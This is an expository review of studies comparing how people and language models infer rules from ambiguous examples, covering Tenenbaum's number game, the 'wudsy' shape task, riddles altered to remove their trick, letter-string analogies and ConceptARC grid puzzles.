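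Current models would probably do almost perfectly when the prompt names the feature, so that half of AmbiBench may no longer separate them from people or from each other. The half that doesn't name the feature can't become too easy in this way, because it has no right answer. Rerunning it would be inexpensive, but it would need more people than the original. With 100 people for each pair of features, the standard error on the share who prefer one reading would be at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 18 for the original eight or nine people per feature.

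## Which rule people and models infer from examples

Tamkin and colleagues built each AmbiBench prompt around two candidate rules. Two older tasks from psychology allow many more rules, and researchers have now tested people and language models on the same items in both. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers and judges which others belong with them. In the other task, a learner works out which shapes the invented word "wudsy" describes. Researchers who gave models the number game concluded that people and models generalise in fundamentally different ways, but those who used the wudsy task concluded that models can learn rules much as people do.

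### How people play the number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts numbers up to 100 only if they fit a concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". Participants saw one or four numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 a little above 9, and 17 a little above 87, so both arithmetic properties and closeness to 16 mattered. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers, even though the examples also fit "even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 32". After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, people accepted nearby numbers. Their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three steps beyond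 the largest and smallest examples.

The game has no right answers. Ellis (2023) points out in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* that nothing determines whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60. People's answers after seeing a single number are therefore close to a pure default reading.

### The Bayesian model and the size principle

Tenenbaum explained these answers with a model that uses Bayes' rule to weigh 5,083 candidate concepts at once. Of these, 5,050 are intervals of consecutive numbers, such as 20 to 30, some containing only one number. The other 33 are mathematical, such as the even numbers, the primes, the multiples of ten and the powers of two.

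Each concept has a prior, which is its probability before any examples appear. Tenenbaum gave half of the total probability to the 33 mathematical concepts and half to the 5,050 intervals, so a mathematical concept starts with about 150 times the probability of an average interval.

The examples then change these probabilities. The model assumes that they come at random from the concept, so a concept h that contains all n examples has the likelihood

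P(examples | h) = (1 ÷ size of h)^n

A concept that leaves out any of the examples has a likelihood of 0. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. Both are among the six powers of two from 2 to 64 and among the fifty even numbers up to 100.

Powers of two: (1/6)² = 1/36

Even numbers: (1/50)² = 1/2,500

Ratio: 2,500 ÷ 36 = 69.4

The two examples are thus about 69 times as likely if the concept is "powers of two" as if it is "even numbers". If the program accepted every even number, two random examples would be unlikely to both be powers of two. This preference for narrower concepts is called the size principle, and it grows quickly with the number of examples. The ratio is about 8 after one example and about 4,800 after four. The ratio doesn't include prior beliefs, so someone who had considered "even numbers" 69 times as plausible beforehand would now find the two concepts about equally plausible.

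Each concept's posterior probability is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. The model then scores a new number by adding the posteriors of all the concepts that contain it, rather than using only the most probable concept. Suppose that only three concepts were possible, all with the same prior: the powers of two, the even numbers and the numbers from 1 to 10.

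| New number | Concepts that contain it | After 8 | After 2 and 8 | After 2, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Powers of two, even numbers | 65% | 74% | 82% |
| 10 | Even numbers, 1 to 10 | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| 9 | 1 to 10 | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| 24 | Even numbers | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |

After one example, several concepts remain plausible and the judgments are spread out. More examples concentrate the probability on one concept, and the judgments move towards yes or no. People's ratings changed in the same way.

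Tenenbaum also tested the model with parts removed. The full version accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it accounted for 74%, because its predictions did not sharpen after four examples. A version that always used the narrowest fitting concept accounted for only 47%. It generalized much too little after one example, since the narrowest concept that contains 16 is the number 16 alone.

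*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) also finds support for the principle outside the number game, in a diverse group of datasets, but calls its standing as a general law "far from conclusive".

### o1-mini and the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people's answers in the number game with those of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The human data came from an earlier experiment, reported by Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, which collected 272,700 yes-or-no answers. The dataset covers 255 sets of one to four example numbers. For each set, people judged numbers from 1 to 100, giving about 11 answers per question. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini each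 question ten times.

They then measured how far each set of answers was from the Bayesian model's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 means no difference). The average was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. Neither figure measures the distance between people and o1-mini, but Bazigaran and Sohn also compared those two directly and found that people's answers were closer to the Bayesian model's than to o1-mini's. They don't report how far one half of the human sample diverges from the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.36 is noise.

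People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Shown only 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with it, such as multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted almost nothing but 10. With two numbers far apart, such as 70 and 15, both people and o1-mini found a rule that fitted. With two close together, such as 10 and 3, people were gradually less likely to accept numbers farther from the examples, but o1-mini's answers showed no such gradual decline. By the fourth example, o1-mini diverged from the Bayesian model about as much as people did.

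Bazigaran and Sohn next varied the Bayesian model to see which version came closest to each.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

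In the fitted settings, the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules is 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn take this as a sign that o1-mini relies more on rules and less on closeness than people do. The value of 0.9 suggests that people also strongly prefer rules. Even the fitted version is 0.49 away from o1-mini, so its settings are at best a rough description of that model.

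In the human column, the model without the size principle matched people slightly better than the standard version did, though the fitted full model matched them best. Choosing a single concept instead of averaging over all of them made the match much worse, so these data support averaging more clearly than they support the size principle.

### Why o1-mini accepted only the number it saw

The version that ignores the prior and picks the concept with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini fails to generalise from one number because it relies on maximum likelihood. But after one example, the concept with the highest likelihood is always the interval that contains only that number. A model that accepts only 10 after seeing 10 will match this version whatever the cause, so the good fit gives little evidence about why o1-mini fails to generalise.

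It also conflicts with the fitted preference for rules. A value of 1 means that intervals have no prior probability, including intervals of one number. Yet the best-fitting version uses one-number intervals to account for o1-mini's answers to single numbers.

A simpler explanation is that o1-mini had to answer yes or no. After seeing 16, people in Tenenbaum's experiment rated 64 about 50% likely to belong, and most other numbers lower. A respondent with the same graded expectations who answered yes only when the probability was above one half would reject almost everything except 16. After four examples the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the same respondent would look almost perfectly Bayesian. This cut-off could also remove the gradual slope around neighbouring numbers.

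People in the later dataset also had to answer yes or no, but each average combines answers from at least nine people. One person might be thinking of multiples of 5 and another of numbers near 10, so the average can be graded even if each person is decisive. Ten runs of one model may not vary in this way. Asking o1-mini for ratings from 1 to 7, the scale Tenenbaum's participants used, would show whether graded expectations underlie its refusals.

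The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Bigelow and Piantadosi asked people which other numbers were likely to belong to the set, so people could guess. A bare yes-or-no question about membership can sound like a request for proof, which one example can't provide for any other number. Bazigaran and Sohn used minimal instructions and left better prompts to future work.

Ellis's results suggest that prompt wording doesn't fully explain the difference between people and models, at least for GPT-4. The prompt named four possible concepts, "even", "between 30 and 45", "a power of 3" and "less than 10", so GPT-4 had examples of both rules and intervals. Even after Ellis corrected for any general tendency to say yes too often or too rarely, GPT-4's judgments were "decidedly different from humans". However, Ellis pooled sets of one and four numbers, so this doesn't show that GPT-4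 had the same trouble with single numbers. The correction is also limited because Ellis estimated GPT-4's probability of answering yes from ten samples, and if all ten are no, it can't recover differences in degree.

Another part of the same study makes a lack of suitable concepts a less likely explanation. Ellis had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, propose concepts in English from the example numbers. A separate procedure weighted each proposal by its prior and likelihood, then averaged over the proposals as Tenenbaum's model does. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human ratings, this system very closely predicted ratings it hadn't seen. Even an unfitted prior gave a decent match. Codex could evidently suggest the concepts that people consider, though o1-mini is a different model and might not.

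Bazigaran and Sohn also tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and a version of GPT-4o, and found that these models' answers had less structure than o1-mini's. DeepSeek-V3 rarely went beyond the given numbers. At temperature 0, Llama 3 8B often accepted nearly every number or none, which looks more like trouble with the question format than a judgment about the numbers. All of these models date from 2024, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of more recent ones.

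### Learning what "wudsy" means

The second task gives the learner much more evidence. Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published the human experiment in 2016. Each participant saw groups of one to five shapes. The shapes were circles, triangles or rectangles, in three sizes and three colours. For each group, the participant guessed which shapes were "wudsy", a made-up word, and then learned which ones were before moving on to the next group. A full list had 25 groups, or about 75 shapes.

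The lists were based on 112 rules. Of these, 34 were propositional, meaning they combine a shape's own features using words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78, called relational here, also required first-order logic, usually because they depend on the rest of the group, as in "the same colour as another object".

Three sizes, three colours and three outlines make 27 kinds of shape. Even if the label depends only on a shape's own features, there are 2^27 (about 134 million) ways to divide the kinds into wudsy and not wudsy. Each new kind that appears with its label halves the number of divisions that still fit. If shapes appear at random, a learner who has seen 15 shapes will have missed about 15 of the kinds, which leaves about 33,000 divisions. After 75 shapes, one or two kinds are typically still missing. More than one rule therefore fits the examples for most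 of the experiment, and a learner who does well early must prefer the sort of rule that the experimenters chose.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave this task to ten language models, including the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They described the shapes in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and the prompt included the correct labels for all earlier groups. They also told the models that the rule might depend on other objects in the group. For each rule, they compared the models with an average of about 22 people who had seen the same list.

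| | All rules, whole list | All rules, last quarter | Propositional rules, last quarter | Relational rules, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.4% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.4% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 76.9% | 81.5% | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.5% | 84.0% | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The best models were about as accurate as people overall. By the last quarter of each list, they were more accurate than people on propositional rules and less accurate on relational ones. Gemma 7B, a base model from Google, came closest to people on the relational rules. Each model went through each list only once, so Loo and colleagues couldn't run the usual significance tests.

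A learner can evidently get many labels right on the relational rules without inferring the rule, perhaps by giving the more common label or copying the labels of similar shapes. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, got 70.9% in the last quarter of a shorter list, not far below GPT-4's 73.7%.

Ellis had previously found that GPT-4 scored well below people on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompts or changes to GPT-4 could explain why the two studies' results differ. When they tried to repeat their April 2024 result in March 2025, using the same named version of GPT-4, its overall accuracy fell from 76.4% to 73.0%. They attribute the drop to changes OpenAI made in the meantime. But they had also changed the instructions, because the model now refused to answer more often, so the cause isn't certain.

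### The rules GPT-4 stated

To find out what GPT-4 had inferred, Loo and colleagues asked it to describe the rule before labelling each new group. They turned its descriptions into short programs and checked whether those programs produced the same labels as GPT-4. For propositional rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. On average, its stated rules fitted 90.1% of the labels it had already seen.

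By the end of the list, though, only 15 of its 34 stated rules (44.1%) were equivalent to the true propositional rule. A Bayesian model that builds rules from logical parts reached 82.4%. The 44.1% may be slightly too high, because a stated rule counted as equivalent if it fitted every label so far, and some kinds of shape may not have appeared yet.

GPT-4's descriptions were often long-winded, such as "blue or (yellow or green circle)" for the equivalent rule "circle or blue". For "circle and blue" it gave "large and blue", which is not equivalent but fits 85% of the labels. None of its final descriptions of relational rules was equivalent to the true rule. For "same color as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that aren't green, which fits only 39% of the labels. It seems to have combined features of earlier shapes labeled wudsy instead of comparing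 shapes within a group.

Loo and colleagues conclude from the high consistency between GPT-4's rules and labels that both come from a common representation. This argument is weakened by the fact that GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could have based the labels on what it had just written. Its accuracy also fell when it had to state a rule, from 98.7% to 93.4% on propositional rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on relational rules. These drops suggest that it labels shapes somewhat differently when it isn't asked for a rule. The consistency shows that GPT-4 can apply the rule it states, but not that this rule explains its accuracy when it only gives labels.

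Nobody knows how people's descriptions would compare. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for their rules, but the replies were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be following. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may sometimes manage with a list of features when the experimenter intended a relational rule.

### Equal accuracy with different rules

One of the propositional rules was "circle implies blue", meaning every shape is wudsy except circles that aren't blue. GPT-4 ended with the rule "rectangle or triangle", and the Bayesian model ended with the equivalent "not circle". Another learner might decide that everything except a green circle is wudsy.

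| Shapes | True rule | "Not a circle" | "Anything but a green circle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and rectangles (18 kinds) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue circles (3 kinds) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yellow circles (3 kinds) | No | No | Yes |
| Green circles (3 kinds) | No | No | No |
| Kinds labelled correctly | 27 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 24 of 27 |

Both mistaken learners are right about 24 of the 27 kinds, so if all kinds are equally common, each has an expected accuracy of 89%. Yet they disagree about every blue circle and every yellow circle, which together make up 22% of the kinds. If one learner were a person and the other a model, comparing only their accuracy scores would suggest that they agree perfectly.

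A learner with the wrong rule can also get a perfect score. Only blue circles distinguish "not a circle" from the true rule, and the last quarter of a list has about 18 shapes. The chance that none of them is a blue circle is (8/9)^18, or 12%. To tell whether people and models have learned the same rule, researchers have to look at which shapes each gets wrong.

### Matching people's mistakes

In their third experiment, Loo and colleagues compared the share of people who called each shape wudsy with the probability that a model gave to "True". They summarised the match as R², the squared correlation between the two, which is 1 if one rises and falls exactly in line with the other. A model scores higher if it is less certain where people disagree and if it makes the mistakes that most people make. R² can be high even when the percentages differ. If 20%, 50% and 80% of people call three shapes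 wudsy, a model that gives "True" probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60% for those shapes has an R² of 1.

Without further training, Gemma 7B had an R² of about 0.48, although it was as accurate as people. GPT-4 had about the same R² when Loo and colleagues measured it in 2025, and Ellis had earlier reported about 0.42.

They then tuned Gemma 7B, adjusting about 2% of its weights so that its probabilities matched people's answers on a separate set of lists, which used the same 112 rules with different shapes. On lists it hadn't seen, its R² rose to 0.848. It fitted people's answers significantly better than the Bayesian model did, and for many rules its accuracy rose and dipped at the same points as people's. Ellis's combination of a language model and Bayesian weighing had reached 0.81, though on only the first 15 groups of each list. With about 22 people per list, chance alone can move a human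 percentage by 10 points or so, so even a perfect model of people would have an R² somewhat below 1.

Learning the task better doesn't fully explain this result. When Loo and colleagues tuned Gemma 7B on the correct labels instead of people's answers as a control, its accuracy rose to 92.7%, well above people's, but its R² reached only 0.576.

Even the version tuned on human answers never learned the rule "same color as another object." It stayed near chance, while people reached high accuracy by the end of the list. The Bayesian model also learned the rule.

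### Rules left out of the tuning

In the third experiment, Gemma 7B may have memorised something about how people respond to each of the 112 rules. In the fourth, Loo and colleagues tuned it on 92 rules and tested it on the other 20. It fitted people's answers on those 20 much better than the untuned model did, and not significantly worse than a version tuned on all 112. Memorised responses to particular rules therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although with only 20 rules the test could have missed a modest difference between the two tuned versions.

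The 20 rules shared parts with the rules in the tuning set. A model tuned on "circle or blue, but not both" has already trained on most of the parts of "circle or not blue, but not both". For a harder test, Loo and colleagues used two rules that Ellis had invented. Under one, a shape is "wudsy" if it has the most common colour in its group; under the other, it is wudsy if it has the least common. Ellis had tested these rules on 16 people, recruited mostly from one university department, who learned "most common" after about two groups and "least common" after about three.

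On these rules the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one. Adding the "least common" rule to the tuning raised the fit on "most common" only from 0 to 0.22. Tuning on human answers therefore seems to have taught Gemma 7B which of the available ingredients people favour, but not a general human sense of which rules are natural. Loo and colleagues similarly think that tuning mostly reweighted concepts the model already had. The result for these rules is much less secure than the one for the 20 rules, because it rests on one list per rule and about eight people per list.

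### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two studies conflict much less if we compare only untuned models. Bazigaran and Sohn tested o1-mini as OpenAI supplied it, while the best fit in the wudsy task came from a model that Loo and colleagues had trained on people's answers to the same kind of question. Untuned Gemma 7B and GPT-4 accounted for less than half of the variation in those answers. Both studies found that untuned models differ a good deal from people. Loo and colleagues also showed that training can remove much of the difference, but nobody has tried this training with o1-mini in the number game.

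The amount of evidence also matters. o1-mini differed most from people after one example, and much less after four. A wudsy learner gets about 75 labelled shapes, so most of the answers in the average come after far more than four examples. The number game also shows only numbers that belong to the concept, so a player who takes the concept too narrowly never finds out, whereas a wudsy learner sees the correct labels after every group.

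The measures also favour different models. Bazigaran and Sohn mainly judged models by how closely they matched a Bayesian model, which is reasonable in a game where the Bayesian model predicts people well. In the wudsy task, tuned Gemma 7B predicted people better than the Bayesian model did, so that standard would have counted some of its human-like answers against it. Loo and colleagues also read Gemma 7B's probabilities directly, which preserves its uncertainty, while o1-mini could only answer yes or no.

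A fairer comparison would give one untuned model both tasks and measure its probabilities in each. It would use only the first few groups of the wudsy lists, where people have seen about as many examples as in the number game. Loo and colleagues already have the human answers to those groups, which are also the most informative about default readings.

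## Puzzles that look familiar or allow an unintended rule

Nobody who took the wudsy test could have known the rules in advance, but riddles are common on the web, usually with their answers. A riddle's form alone also suggests that the obvious reading is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) kept that form but removed the trick, to test whether people and models would still look for one.

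### Riddles with the trick removed

One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is just three days after Friday. (The items in the experiment itself had Sunday and a one-night stay, but they work the same way.)

| Meaning of "Friday" | He rides out on Friday | He rides out on Monday |
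|---|---|---|
| A day of the week | Doesn't add up | Works |
| The horse's name | Works | Works, if Monday is a day |

Only the original riddle requires the reader to give up the ordinary meaning of "Friday". The altered riddle makes sense either way, so a respondent who mentions the horse has chosen that reading without needing it. In most of the other pairs, the original answer doesn't fit the altered version. For example, a piano "has keys but can't open locks", but it is plainly the wrong answer for something that has keys and can open locks.

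The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and made an altered version of each by changing a few words. Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times, each time in a new conversation that asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults recruited through Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. Two coders judged the people's answers, and a language model judged the models' answers; its judgments closely matched a human coder's on a sample. They marked each answer as right or wrong, and as "inventive" if it relied on a trick or "literal" if it took the question at face value.

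| | Genuine riddles: correct | Altered riddles: correct | Genuine riddles: inventive | Altered riddles: inventive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |

The accuracy gap between people and models is about as large on the genuine riddles (34 points) as on the altered ones (30 points), but the reasons differ. Most people looked for a trick in the genuine riddles but often failed to find the right one. When answers are classed only as inventive or literal, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between people and models is 0.04 on the genuine riddles and 0.13 on the altered ones. People and models therefore disagree about the kind of question mainly on the altered riddles, where the trick is missing. Consistent with this, inventive answers made up 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, while literal answers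 made up only 57.6% of people's errors on genuine ones.

The test treated people and models slightly differently. Each person saw both kinds of question in one sitting and could notice that some had no catch, while the models saw each question on its own. Several items also ask how something is possible, which is an odd question to ask about something ordinary, so a sensible reader might suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that expecting a trick is reasonable if nearly all riddle-like text contains one. They reply that the models still don't check whether the content justifies that expectation. Their reply seems right for the piano item, where the piano contradicts the question, but less convincing for the horse item, where there is no contradiction.

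### What the models remembered

The researchers also tested whether models had memorized the genuine riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word.

| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Genuine riddles: correct | Altered riddles: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
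| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that remembered more riddles solved more of them, but stronger models might be better at both. After accounting for differences between models and between riddles, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a right answer rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. This is good evidence that models can give a remembered answer instead of the one the question calls for.

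Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet got 86% of the altered ones right, against 35% for Claude. The researchers estimate that Gemini gave inventive answers to about 3% of the altered riddles, and Claude to 78%. Gemini mostly switched strategy, and its score raised the average for all nine models to 50.7%. The other eight averaged 46%. Gemini also did slightly better than people on the altered riddles, so the finding that people and models fail in opposite directions doesn't apply to every model.

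A more serious limitation is that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers turned it off for Qwen3.5 because responses kept timing out, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with it on. A model that first checked the cowboy's dates might find that it didn't need the horse, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

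The pattern appears in logic puzzles as well as riddles. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models solved 25 well-known puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions. Many of their wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzles.

### Valid answers missing from the key

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while scoring they found that other answers sometimes worked too. For example, a cowboy who rides in on Sunday, stays the night and leaves on Sunday could have arrived at midnight as the day began and left that morning, so his horse need not be called Sunday. The percentages above come from a permissive scheme that accepts such answers. Under the original strict scheme, people's accuracy falls from 50.5% to 36.7% on the genuine riddles and from 80.5% to 77.4% on the altered ones. About one in seven of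 people's answers to genuine riddles was a valid solution that counted as wrong under the strict scheme. The main result holds under both schemes, and all nine models did worse on the altered riddles either way.

Even the permissive key is sometimes too narrow. In one riddle, the end of the year is December 31st, and the question is "what is the end of Christmas?" The only accepted answer is the letter S. "December 25th" counts as an error, although it uses "end" in the same sense as the first half of the riddle. People's scores on genuine riddles are therefore low partly because the key excludes a reasonable default reading.

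One altered item can't show which reading a solver chose. After the words "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars", the question is whether you can spell "that" without any T's. The answer is no whether "that" means the word itself or the whole warning, since both contain a T.

### If abc becomes abd

The riddles usually have one answer that their authors prefer for a good reason. Letter-string analogies are more open-ended. Douglas Hofstadter proposed them in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk or xyz change to?

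| Rule that turns abc into abd | ijk becomes | xyz becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | ijl | xya, if a follows z |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd | xyd |
| Replace every c with d | ijk | xyz |
| Replace the whole string with abd | abd | abd |

People most often answer ijl, according to Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*. The rule behind that answer, moving the last letter forward, can't be applied to xyz because nothing comes after z. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013) describes how some people solve this. They notice that xyz is at the end of the alphabet just as abc is at the beginning, so they move the first letter back instead, which gives wyz. Many others still assume that z is the letter to change.

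Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program, Copycat, to model this kind of thinking. Huang says such a program should give each answer about as often as people do. Later comparisons with language models measured accuracy instead. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 and 57 students, and GPT-3 did better overall. They used their own judgment of what showed abstract reasoning to decide which answers were correct. Someone who consistently replaced the last letter with d would have scored badly without breaking any stated rule.

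### Altered alphabets

The next question was whether GPT-3 had worked the analogies out or whether similar ones had appeared in its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West found in *Response* (2023) that its accuracy fell when the problems used a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test on 263 people and three GPT models, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the new order. On the simplest problems, the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols, while people's stayed fairly constant.

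A lower score could mean that the models preferred a different rule or that they had no workable rule. Lewis and Mitchell therefore sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. In one problem, b f g h i becomes e f g h i, which makes the letters consecutive. The same repair turns h i r k l into h i j k l, the expected answer. A person who answered e i r k l had replaced the first letter with e, as in the example. Such alternative rules explained 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

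These percentages are easy to misread because the models made many more errors. Multiplying each one by the corresponding error rate gives a rough breakdown of all answers to the simplest problems.

| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 75% | 45% | 49% |
| Answer that fits another valid rule | 9% | 12% | 3% |
| Answer that fits neither | 15% | 43% | 48% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 followed a valid alternative rule about as often as people did, and differed from them mainly in giving far more answers that fit no valid rule. The results on altered alphabets are therefore better evidence of the models' difficulty in applying a rule than of which rule they prefer. The breakdown is only approximate, since the researchers examined fewer than 200 errors per group and spread the models' errors evenly over problem types and alphabets. GPT-4's alternative rules were all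 literal substitutions like the one above, while people sometimes found more inventive ones, such as moving a letter by the same number of steps as in the example.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu, the original researchers, test their objection that the trouble lies in counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find each letter's position without being told to, and it did about as well as people. Valid alternative rules accounted for 46% of its remaining errors, close to the 39% for people.

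GPT-4 may have improved partly because the version with code could also reason in writing, while the version without it had to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also tested GPT-4 on the order of letters in the new alphabets. It named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter in 97% of cases where a letter had moved. Finding a neighbouring letter evidently wasn't the problem, though a full analogy takes several such steps. The results in the reply make it unlikely that GPT-4 lacked a preference for the expected rules, since it followed them once it had better means of carrying them out.

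GPT-4 with code sometimes gave no answer and responded that the pattern was too uncertain. Webb and colleagues regenerated the response until it contained an answer. This was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it discarded the responses that noted the ambiguity.

These error counts don't show how answers to a single problem spread over its possible readings. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) studies a different kind of analogy but gives some idea of what to expect. It reports that the most common answer accounted for 64% of people's responses and 85% of models', even after the researchers removed answers that occurred only once. Raters preferred the models' answers on average, but no model had a significant advantage when the researchers compared only the most common answers. The models scored higher largely because they gave fewer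 unusual answers, and people's unusual answers tended to be worse.

### Stating the rule for a grid puzzle

With letter strings, researchers have to guess the solver's rule from the answer, but with grid puzzles they can ask the solver to state it. François Chollet introduced the best-known set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) offers simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Mitchell (2023) tested GPT-4 on them in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* and found that it was still far behind people.

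Two years later, the best model was about as accurate as people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to three models that reason before answering. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 55.0%. In an earlier study, people saw the grids as pictures and got 73% right.

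The models also had to state the rule, and the researchers sorted these rules into three classes. An intended rule is the one the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them from low to high and take the second smallest. Two made-up rows show how the rules can agree or differ:

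| Row of colour codes | Colour in the middle | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 2, 8 | 2 | 5 |

If all the examples resemble the first row, they fit both rules. Claude's rule also gave the correct output for the test grid, so its answer counted as a success. Only a disambiguating item like the second row would have revealed the difference.

The next table covers only the grids that each respondent got right.

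| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, against 7% for people. The size of this gap is uncertain because some of the rules people wrote were unclear. Leaving those out, people stated the intended rule 91% of the time. If all of the unclear rules were unintended or wrong, that figure would be 74%, about level with o3 and below Claude. That is unlikely, because some participants wrote nothing useful. People probably do state the intended rule more often than the models.

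Unintended rules also explain many of the models' failures. For 52% of the grids that o3 got wrong, its rule fitted all the examples but wasn't the intended one. The figure was 25% for Gemini and 21% for Claude. These errors resemble answering by negation when the experimenter had chosen proper nouns, because the model's rule worked on everything it had seen but the test grid required another. The earlier study didn't record people's rules for grids they got wrong, so nobody knows whether people's errors are similar.

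### Numbers that people never saw

A person looking at the pictures would have been unlikely to think of some of the models' unintended rules. The text version writes each colour as a digit from 0 to 9, and the models often used the order of these digits, or whether they were odd or even. In one puzzle, o3 overwrote cells with "the largest colour". People saw only colours, which have no numerical order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this.

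Models used other shortcuts that don't depend on digits. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the intended rule involves the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. A person could use this rule too, but would probably see the pile first. When the puzzles were given as text, about 71% of the models' valid rules for this group were unintended, compared with about 30% over all groups. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which tended to mention cells, rows and values.

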